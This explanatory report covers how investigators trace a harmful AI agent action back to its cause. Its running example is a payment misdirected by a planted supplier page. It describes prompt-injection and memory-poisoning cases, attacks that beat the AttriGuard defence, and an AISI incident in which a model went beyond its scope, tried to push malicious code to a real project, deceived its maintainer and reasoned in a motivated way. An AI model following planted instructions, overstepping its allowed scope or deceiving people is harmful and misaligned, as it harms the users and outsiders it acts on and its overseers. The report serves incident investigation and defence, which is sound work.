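This difference handles both cases where other simple scores fail. If two identical sentences each produce the action alone with probability 0.9, each scores log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0. An irrelevant sentence that produces it with probability 0.001 scores log(0.001 / 0.9) ≈ −6.8, so the two copies rank first. Leave-one-out would give all three the same score. Two sentences that work only in combination also score about 0 and rank above irrelevant ones.

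Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs of an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B. One agent was a family finance adviser instructed to be extremely frugal. After a user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, the agent recommended a $1,000 office chair. The user's report got the highest score, although nobody had planted it. Across the eight runs, all five human annotators had picked the top-ranked sentence in 94% of tests, compared with 81% for leave-one-out and for ContextCite. The sample is small, and the annotators were only judging what had probably influenced the agent.

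A much larger test gave worse results. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled the main cause of an action in 1,351 runs, including 532 with an unsafe action. For the unsafe actions, the table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Method | Cause directly before the action | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|
| Increase at each step | 41% | 30% |
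| Leave-one-out | 85% | 37% |

The components between cause and action probably explain the decline. An agent that has read a planted instruction may write a plan based on it and make several preparatory calls. The plan and the calls also make the final action more likely.

In some unsafe runs, Chen and colleagues also labelled the steps through which the hostile influence spread (the attack chain) and the steps that carried out the harmful action (the execution chain). The three components that leave-one-out ranked highest covered 64% to 90% of the execution chains but only 21% to 29% of the attack chains, depending on where the runs came from. An investigator looking for a planted text needs the attack chain more. Language models helped to write the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. They tested only these two simple methods, so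 a better one may well exist.

### Rerunning a step with weakened observations

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests causes by rerunning a single step. It is a live defence that intercepts each tool call and either allows or blocks it.

Its basis is a definition they call action-level causal attribution. At each step, the agent has the user's task *T*, its own earlier actions *A* and its observations *O*, meaning everything its tools have returned. A proposed tool call is intent-supported if the task justifies it, given what has happened so far. It is observation-driven if producing it takes more influence from the observations than the task warrants. In the ideal case, one would measure this as the control effect of the observations on a call *c*:

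CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c* | *T*, *A*, *O*) − log *p*(*c* | *T*, *A*, *O*⁰)

*O*⁰ is a hypothetical version of the observations that contains the same facts but can't steer the agent. Suppose an email tells an agent to forward the user's passport number. The probability that the agent forwards it is 0.9 with the original email and 0.01 with a version that can't steer the agent. The control effect is log(0.9 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5, so the call is observation-driven.

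Nobody can construct *O*⁰ exactly, and commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities. AttriGuard therefore approximates the comparison:

1. A language model rewrites the observations. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports of what a text contains. "Pay all open invoices to the new account" becomes a statement that the text asks for such payments. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons that a text gives for an action.
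2. The agent's model chooses its next call again, using the rewritten observations but the same earlier actions. Keeping those actions fixed stops the rerun from drifting away from the original for unrelated reasons.
3. If the model proposes the same call again, the harness executes the original. If it proposes the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the task. If it doesn't propose the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

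No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against agents with AttriGuard. The test covered 882 combinations of a user task and a planted goal, with four attack designs and four models. Without AttriGuard, about 17% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% on Llama-3.3-70B. When there was no attack, adding AttriGuard changed the share of ordinary tasks completed from 58% to 67% on Gemini and from 60% to 54% on Llama. In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker setting that rewrote structured data but not commands let 12% of attacks through.

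Average run time rose from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama, where the agent also used about twice as many tokens. CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's steps without looking at outside data, also stopped every attack but took 165 seconds on Gemini and completed far fewer tasks.

He and colleagues then used a program to optimise attacks against each defence, with 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. The program beat AttriGuard in 7% of cases on Gemini and 10% on Llama, and the other defences in 25% to 82%. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. A mild hint that the site had more information was enough, because looking something up is a plausible part of many tasks.

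### What an investigator can reuse

The most useful part for an investigation is rerunning a step with the earlier actions fixed. An investigator can take the context of step 20 from the log and test that step without repeating the previous 19, any of which might turn out differently. No user is waiting, so the investigator can repeat each rerun to see how often the call recurs. AttriGuard weakens all observations together, so it can't identify which one was responsible, but an investigator can weaken one text at a time.

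Holding an agent's earlier actions fixed during a rerun can also hide a cause. Suppose an agent reads a page containing a planted instruction at step 3, writes that it must now send open invoices to the new account, and makes the payment at step 20. When the investigator reruns step 20, the agent's sentence is still in the context, so the agent may still make the payment even if the planted page has been weakened. The investigator then has to rerun step 3 as well, to see whether the agent would have written that sentence without the page.

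False alarms are another concern in long runs. Llama completed roughly 20% fewer travel-booking tasks with AttriGuard, which He and colleagues attribute to random variation between the original step and the rerun. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and AttriGuard must allow every legitimate one. If the payment does not recur in a single rerun, an investigator therefore has only weak evidence that the changed text caused it.

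AttriGuard would probably have approved the first wrong payment. The employee had asked the agent to pay the packaging firm, and the altered page contained a false number but no command. AttriGuard's rewriting is designed to preserve the number. If the probability of paying 4471 fell from 0.9 to 0.88 after the rewriting, the control effect would be about 0.02. To test the effect of a false fact, an investigator has to remove it or replace it with another value, because weakening the tone of the surrounding text leaves the fact in place.

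### The source of a value and the cause of a decision

The question "Which text caused the payment?" combines at least two questions, where a value such as the account number came from and what caused the agent to decide to pay anyone at all. These can have different answers.

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a money transfer in the AgentDojo benchmark. A user asks an agent to read a file and update her address. The file contains her new address and a planted instruction to send money to a stranger's account and mention the music service she subscribes to. The agent looks through her past transactions, finds a payment of 50 for Spotify Premium, and sends 50 to the stranger with "Spotify Premium" as the subject line.

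| Question | Payment to the packaging firm, 10 March | Transfer in AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent pay at all? | The employee's request | The planted instruction in the file |
| Where did the recipient's account come from? | The altered supplier page | The same file |
| Where did the amount come from? | The genuine invoice | The user's genuine transaction history |

An investigator who traced only the amount of the AgentDojo transfer would end up at an accurate bank record, and one who asked only why the packaging firm's payment was made would end up at an employee who did nothing wrong.

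The fix also depends on the answers. In the AgentDojo case, a rule that only the user can start a payment would have prevented the transfer, but it would not have helped the payments company, which needed to check the account number against another source.

For the April payment, an employee decided to pay again and the agent took the account number from the summary, but this doesn't explain why the agent relied on the summary instead of the corrected page. The summary may have described the number as the firm's current account. The investigator could test this by rerunning the step with the number left in the summary and that description removed.

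### Asking one question at a time

Liu and colleagues point out that Qian's and Chen's methods return one ranking for an action without specifying which part of the action it explains. Their approach, query-conditioned attribution, also takes an auditor's question as input. It returns the step where the relevant information first took effect, called the source, and the later steps that carried that information to the action. For the same payment, asking about the account number should produce a different answer from asking about the company's approval policy.

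A3Bench tests this with 1,396 questions about recorded runs. Three kinds of question use runs from τ²-bench, a customer service simulation: which policy governed an action, where an argument's value came from, and how an earlier failure led to the action. The fourth kind is about what led to an unsafe action and uses runs from AgentDojo. Typically, about 23 steps precede the action, and the source lies five steps before it. GPT-5.6 drafted the reference answers and people checked them. For 18% of the sources, at least one reviewer thought another answer was plausible, and the reviewers then agreed on one.

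The method doesn't need access to the agent's own model. Instead, a small open-weight model reads the run, followed by a choice between the actual action and an alternative without the part in question. For the account number, the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that number. The program computes how sensitive the choice is to each token and gives more weight to tokens that resemble the question. The score of a step *h* with *n* tokens is:

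score(*h*) = (1 / √*n*) × Σ *a*ᵢ exp(*R*ᵢ / *k*)

*a*ᵢ is the sensitivity to token *i*, *R*ᵢ is the token's similarity to the question, and the constant *k* sets how much that similarity counts. Dividing by √*n* keeps long steps from scoring higher just because they have more tokens.

Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, that step is the answer. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their top candidates. The table shows how often this system and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that Liu and colleagues tried, named the correct source on 1,041 questions about runs of GPT-4.1.

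| Question | Small models together | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did the value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The small models took 7.4 seconds per question and Claude took 14.1. Liu and colleagues also ran leave-one-out and Qian's step-by-step method on the same small models. Leave-one-out ranked the correct source first for 32% to 45% of questions, depending on the model, and the step-by-step method did so for 0.1% to 26%. This comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage because neither takes the question into account.

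The small models did worst on the question the payments company most needs to answer. In 73% of those errors, they named a step that reused the value instead of the one that introduced it. In one run, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order and used it to update another order, then the customer's account. When asked where the postcode in the account update came from, the system named the update to the other order.

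Such an error would end the investigation of the April payment too early, at a copy of the number. The investigator also has to answer the question three times, for the payment in session 10, the summary in session 4 and the note in session 1. If the answers were independent and as accurate as in the benchmark, the small models would get all three right in 0.365³ ≈ 5% of cases, and Claude in 0.677³ ≈ 31%. Newer models will probably do better, but for an account number that never changes, a text search combined with recorded sources is more reliable than any of them. Models are more useful where the agent has reworded the content.

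Liu and colleagues also state that their method traces evidence in the visible record and does not establish what happened inside the agent's model. An investigator can use the method's results to choose which text to remove in a rerun.

### Undoing a poisoned memory

Tracing works backwards from the payment, but repair has to work forwards from the bad note to everything the agent derived from it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, present a method that starts once somebody has identified a faulty memory:

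1. Follow the recorded links from the faulty memory to every claim, plan, tool call and note that depended on it.
2. Keep any item that also has independent support, such as a tool result that the faulty memory didn't affect.
3. Delete the faulty memory, and quarantine unsupported notes that repeat its false details. A quarantined note stays available to auditors, but the agent can no longer retrieve it.
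4. Rerun only the affected steps that contributed to the final answer.

The test used GPT-4o and 150 artificial tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. After each successful repair, a fresh agent was given the repaired memory and the same request to see whether the error came back.

| Repair | Answer corrected | Error came back afterwards | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 41% | 20% | 4.0 |
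| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34% | 43% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model choose what to repair | 77% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Follow the recorded links | 85% | 27% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, but rerun almost every step | 84% | 7% | 24.0 |

Erasing everything corrects few answers because it also deletes true information the task requires. Following the links preserved every harmless memory, but the error came back in more than a quarter of the repaired cases, mostly where an outdated memory had survived a failed update. Rerunning almost every step reduced this to 7%, which justifies the 18 extra model calls for an agent that moves money.

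The check for independent support keeps an item if it has one good source, even if that source supports only part of the content. This gap matters for the April payment because the summary from session 4 combines the false account number with a true note about delivery days, so the method could keep the whole summary, including 4471. In the 150 tasks, the method classified 141 of 143 derived memories as supported and quarantined none.

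The method also needs links that the harness recorded at the time, and it can't reverse anything outside the agent's own records. The company would still have to ask its bank to recover the money.

Few systems offer such repair. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. None of the works reported how well recovery worked or what resources it took. Wang and colleagues have since reported some of these figures, though only for artificial tasks.

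Scanning memory for suspicious content is not a substitute for recording where each entry came from. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, includes a test with 30 planted entries. Its recovery score combines how well a measure removes bad entries, keeps good ones and stops the bad ones from returning. Doing nothing and erasing the whole store both score zero. Filters that look for injected commands and leaked secrets scored 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false facts. Recording each entry's origin was the most effective measure in the test, although the test's designers also designed the format that records it.

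Repairing an agent's memory can also destroy evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating a bad memory and saving its history before deleting anything. For the April payment, that means copying the summary, both original notes and the links between them. The survey also recommends recording the reason for each deletion, the places and derived items checked, the tests, and any copies that remained or could not be reached.

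Those tests should check more than ordinary retrieval. The May invoice might go to the right account only because the summary ranked too low to be retrieved that day. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes what an agent can still retrieve after a deletion from what a reader can recover directly from the surviving entries. Before reconnecting the payment tool, the company should also search every remaining note, saved plan and cached result for 4471.

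## When is an attribution strong enough to act on?

The payments company might make five claims about supplier page 118: the harness retrieved it, it contains the account number ending in 4471, the agent cited it, the agent would not have misdirected the money without it, and a particular person planted it to steal the money. Each claim needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the next.

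### Five findings about one page

| Finding | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent received the page | Retrieval record and exact context | Whether the page had any effect |
| The page contains the value used | Text search for 4471 | Whether the agent took the number from this page or from another text |
| The agent cited the page | The citation and the table of labels | Whether the page influenced the agent |
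| Removing the page changes the payment | Counterfactual replay | Who wrote the page, and why |
| A particular person planted it to cause harm | Editing history, login records and evidence of intent | How much responsibility the company and its vendor share |

The findings get stronger down the table, but a stronger finding does not always imply the weaker ones. A planted instruction can cause a wrong payment without containing the account number. An agent can also act on a planted text without citing it, as in some of the runs that Yun and colleagues examined, or cite a page that made no difference to what it did.

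A replay can show that a text helped cause a harmful action, but such texts are often legitimate. If the investigator removed the packaging firm's genuine invoice, the agent would have nothing to pay, so the harmful payment would disappear just as it does when the altered page is removed. Only the packaging firm can settle which of the two is false, by confirming that the invoice is genuine and that the account is not its own.

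Tracing the edit to a person is harder still. The editing history shows which user account made revision 7 on 3 March, but someone may have stolen the password, or an employee may have copied the account number in good faith from a forged letter. The bank's records of who opened account 4471 and who withdrew the money are better evidence of intent than anything in the agent's log.

### Forty replays of the March payment

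Suppose the investigator takes the exact context of the model call that produced the payment on 10 March and runs it 20 times with the payment tool disconnected. The investigator then replaces the altered page with a neutral one of the same length, about the firm's delivery terms, and runs the new context 20 times. Because the two pages are the same length, the other 49 passages stay where they were, and a shorter context can't explain any difference. A run counts as harmful if the agent proposes paying any account except the packaging firm's.

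| Context | Harmful payments | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the altered page | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| With the neutral page | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |

The intervals show which true rates are reasonably compatible with so few runs. If the page made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in this direction would occur by chance about three times in 100 million. The investigator can therefore be confident that the page matters, but less confident about how much, because the difference of 85 percentage points between the two rates has a 95% interval of roughly 58 to 93.

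These are rates, and the company wants to know about one payment. If 5 in 100 runs go wrong without the page, then of the 90 in 100 that go wrong with it, at least 85 would have gone right without it:

(90 − 5) / 90 ≈ 94%

Using the least favourable end of each interval gives a figure of (68 − 25) / 68 ≈ 63%. On either figure, the March payment would more likely than not have gone to the right account without the page. The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the replays as it did on 10 March.

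The one harmful run with the neutral page also needs an explanation. If the agent paid another supplier whose bank details were in the context, that was an ordinary error that no planted text caused. The investigator can also change 4471 on the altered page to an invented number. If the agent then proposes paying the invented account, it is taking the number from that page. If the attacker planted several copies, the investigator has to change them all together, since removing one may have no effect.

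The intervals also assume that the runs are independent. The logged temperature is 0, which should make the model's outputs nearly identical, although Yun and colleagues point out that this setting doesn't guarantee repeatable results from a hosted model, even with a fixed seed. If all 20 outputs were identical, they might provide little more evidence than one. The investigator could then vary incidental details, such as the order of the passages, to see whether the result holds.

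### What 20 clean runs can rule out

Before reconnecting the payment tool, the company quarantines the page and tests the agent 20 times. It makes no wrong payment. If the true rate of wrong payments is *p*, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

An agent that got one payment in seven wrong would pass this test about once in 20 attempts, so at 95% confidence the company can rule out only error rates above about 14%.

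| Clean runs in a row | Highest true rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Two clean runs, as in Yun and colleagues' inconclusive removal experiment, are consistent with almost any failure rate. Even 300 clean runs are consistent with a 1% failure rate, which would mean five wrong payments a month at a company that makes 500. A rule in the harness that stops payments to unfamiliar accounts would protect the company better than further testing.

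### When nobody can recreate the original conditions

The model needed to replay an action may no longer be available. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The government had lifted the controls by the end of the month, but Mythos 5 returned only for a limited group of approved US organisations. To replay a Mythos 5 action, a company outside that group would have needed Anthropic's help or a less reliable substitute model.

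A provider may also change the software around a hosted model without changing the model's name. The runs with the altered page help detect this. If the agent now pays the right account in 19 of 20 runs with the page present, the replay has failed to reproduce the incident, and the investigator can't conclude that the page was harmless in March. Missing log entries can produce the same misleading result, because the replay then uses a context that the model never received.

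Tools also make a whole run harder to replay than a single step. An investigator can replay a single step without calling any tools, because their earlier results are already in the context. For a whole run, the harness can return the recorded results as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If the agent searches for something new or contacts a different supplier, there is no recorded result to return. The investigator can't use the live bank, so something has to simulate the reply, and the model may detect that it is simulated.

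### Replaying the UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, met most of these problems when it investigated an incident of its own. On 28 July 2026, its security team detected unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents under test had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

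The UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that in early August AISI still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

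*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the saved transcript to investigate this. In long tasks, a harness often replaces the agent's history with a summary to save space. The investigators generated such a summary at the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added information to it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about its target.

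The method is counterfactual replay with text added rather than removed. The replays tested explanations for the agent's decision because nobody was looking for a planted document.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't know the maintainer was a real outsider | Add up to 16 pieces of information saying or suggesting so | It continued in every observed run, even with all 16 |
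| It had no clear prohibition | Also add a section forbidding the attack | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| It had good reasons to think the target was simulated | Ask whether the maintainer was real, and check the reasons given | It often gave invalid reasons, all favouring simulation |
| Only Mythos 5 behaves this way | Run other models from the same kind of summary | Six of the seven models, including Mythos 5, often continued |

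Missing information was therefore not a sufficient explanation. The prohibition stopped most runs, but it failed to stop 3 of 25, which is compatible with a true failure rate between about 3% and 31%. The investigators point out that such a rule would usually be in the model's instructions rather than in a summary of earlier work, so a prohibition in the usual place might work better or worse.

The invalid reasons fell into 15 types. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The errors all justified continuing, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore consider them evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the desire to finish the task shapes the conclusion.

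Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. So the model clearly contributed, although AISI's results for other models suggest that the situation did too.

What an agent says in an interview after an incident may not match how it acted. With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task with the same information. If the payments company asked its agent whether it would trust a newly changed account number, a "no" would therefore be poor evidence of what the agent did on 10 March.

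### What the investigation could not settle

AISI excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these replays because it too often suspected it was in a simulation. In a wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%.

Such suspicions can distort a replay, because a model may behave worse if it thinks its targets are imaginary and better if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. In the wider evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models also recognised the test more often. AISI could not tell whether better training or this awareness explained the improvement, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*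 (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the cause.

The replays also could not establish why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training favoured completing tasks, but they had no access to the training details. They relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which nobody could verify independently. METR will do its own review using the transcripts.

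A replay of the March payment gives the model fewer clues because it uses one real context, needs no simulated tools and ends with the proposed payment. The neutral page is the main risk, so it should read like an ordinary supplier page.

### From a technical finding to a legal one

Even a convincing replay may not be enough to settle a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a record is sufficient. Let *D* be a yes-or-no question about particular events, such as whether protected data left the company, and let *E* be the record. *E* is sufficient to answer *D* only if some procedure *f* can produce the correct answer, *f*(*E*), from the record alone in every case the question covers. This test resembles Zhao's argument about two histories with the same log.

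Janssen concludes that the record must have two features:

- **Typing** assigns an event to the relevant legal category, for example by marking a document as confidential or a channel as external.
- **A relation** connects the events, for example by showing that one text derives from another, or that a permission was valid when the agent used it.

Suppose one agent reads confidential papers about a merger and another sends a message to the firm's traders. Both agents have permission to do this, so a list of permitted actions will look normal. The legal question is whether information from the papers reached the traders. Answering it requires a record that identifies the papers as confidential and the traders as people who must not receive them, and that links the message to the papers.

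The same distinction applies to human oversight under the EU AI Act. A log showing that a recruitment agent rejected an applicant at 10:02 might satisfy part of the logging duty in Article 12. Even if the log were tamper-evident, it would not show whether a recruiter had the authority and enough time to stop the rejection, which is relevant to Article 14. Janssen doesn't argue that the Act requires a particular format.

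The argument for the two features is almost true by definition, because Janssen's "bare log" lacks the necessary facts from the outset. Its practical importance depends on how often real logs lack them. The AIMS draft's minimum fields, for instance, cover permissions but not the source of an account number.

Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving the same cases to three groups of experts. One group will get only an action log, another will also get the links between events, and the third will get both links and legal categories. Participants may answer "cannot determine". If the first group does as well as the third on questions that depend on links, the criterion is wrong or trivial. Janssen's July 2026 report contains no results.

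The two features are also necessary but not sufficient, since somebody could label a document falsely or leave out an approval. The criterion does not cover judgements such as whether a system is fair or robust, because these depend on patterns over many events. A court would still have to decide whether the company took reasonable care.

### Does blame follow the attacker or control over the system?

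One view is that the attacker should bear the blame. The person who altered the supplier page chose to steal, while the company and its software vendor were deceived. Every business relies on documents that a determined criminal can forge. Holding the company or vendor legally responsible for each successful forgery would punish them for not having perfect security, which nobody can provide for language models.

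The opposing view is that whoever controls the system is responsible for the harm it causes. The attacker could change a page, but someone else decided to let the agent send money to an unfamiliar account without asking. Planted texts are a known danger, and calling the supplier would have taken little effort. Investigators may never find the attacker, so the people who control the agent are often the only ones who can prevent the next loss.

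Recent incidents with no outside attacker give this second view some support. Dan Lahav, who heads the testing company Irregular Security, attributed several AI hacking incidents to misconfigured isolation controls, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. This explanation puts the blame on his own firm, but it also keeps blame off the models of the developers it works with. Some industry critics likewise blame companies' security lapses, as Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) holds the institute itself to a similar standard, saying that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

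A replay can show that a loss depended on both a forged page and a missing safeguard. Suppose the agent doesn't make the payment when the page is removed, or when the page stays but a person must confirm new account numbers. The loss then required both the forgery and the lack of confirmation. Proving that the page was a cause therefore doesn't absolve the provider or deployer who let the agent act on it.

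How the vendor and the company should share responsibility depends on facts that the replay can't supply. If the company switched off confirmation to save time, it controlled the weakness, but if the vendor's harness had no way to require confirmation, the vendor did. If both took sensible precautions that an insider defeated, the case for blaming only the attacker is much stronger. An investigator should therefore preserve the permissions, settings, warnings and contract, along with the page. The law may also divide responsibility, as Colorado's does between developers and deployers in discrimination cases.

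### How much evidence each decision needs

The company shouldn't wait for the strongest finding before taking the first precaution. How strong an attribution must be to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Decision | Evidence to have first | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the page | The agent retrieved it, and it contains a disputed account number | The agent lacks one page until somebody restores it |
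| Notify a regulator, where the law requires it | A reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused a serious incident | An unnecessary or incomplete report, which the company can correct |
| Claim money from the vendor | Replays, a reliable log and evidence of what the vendor controlled | A costly and perhaps unfounded dispute |
| Accuse a person | Independent evidence of identity and intent | Lasting damage to somebody who may be innocent |

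Quarantine requires little proof because it preserves the page and is reversible. The company should quarantine the page as soon as the packaging firm disputes the number, before running any replays. Deleting the page would require more certainty because it may be impossible to restore.

Article 73 doesn't require the provider of a high-risk agent to identify the responsible text before reporting, so waiting for 40 replays could make the report late. The provider should state in the report which findings it has established and which it only suspects.

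Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, used this kind of graded wording in September 2026. It found that AI agents had tried to hack into the website of Library and Archives Canada, apparently without success. According to the Associated Press, Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, but said they were consistent with activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents. Transluce still reported the attempts to the Canadian government, which could investigate without waiting for a firm attribution.

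The payments company can do the same with the police. It can tell them which user account made revision 7 and give them the login records and the number of the receiving account, without accusing the employee whose user account it was of the theft.
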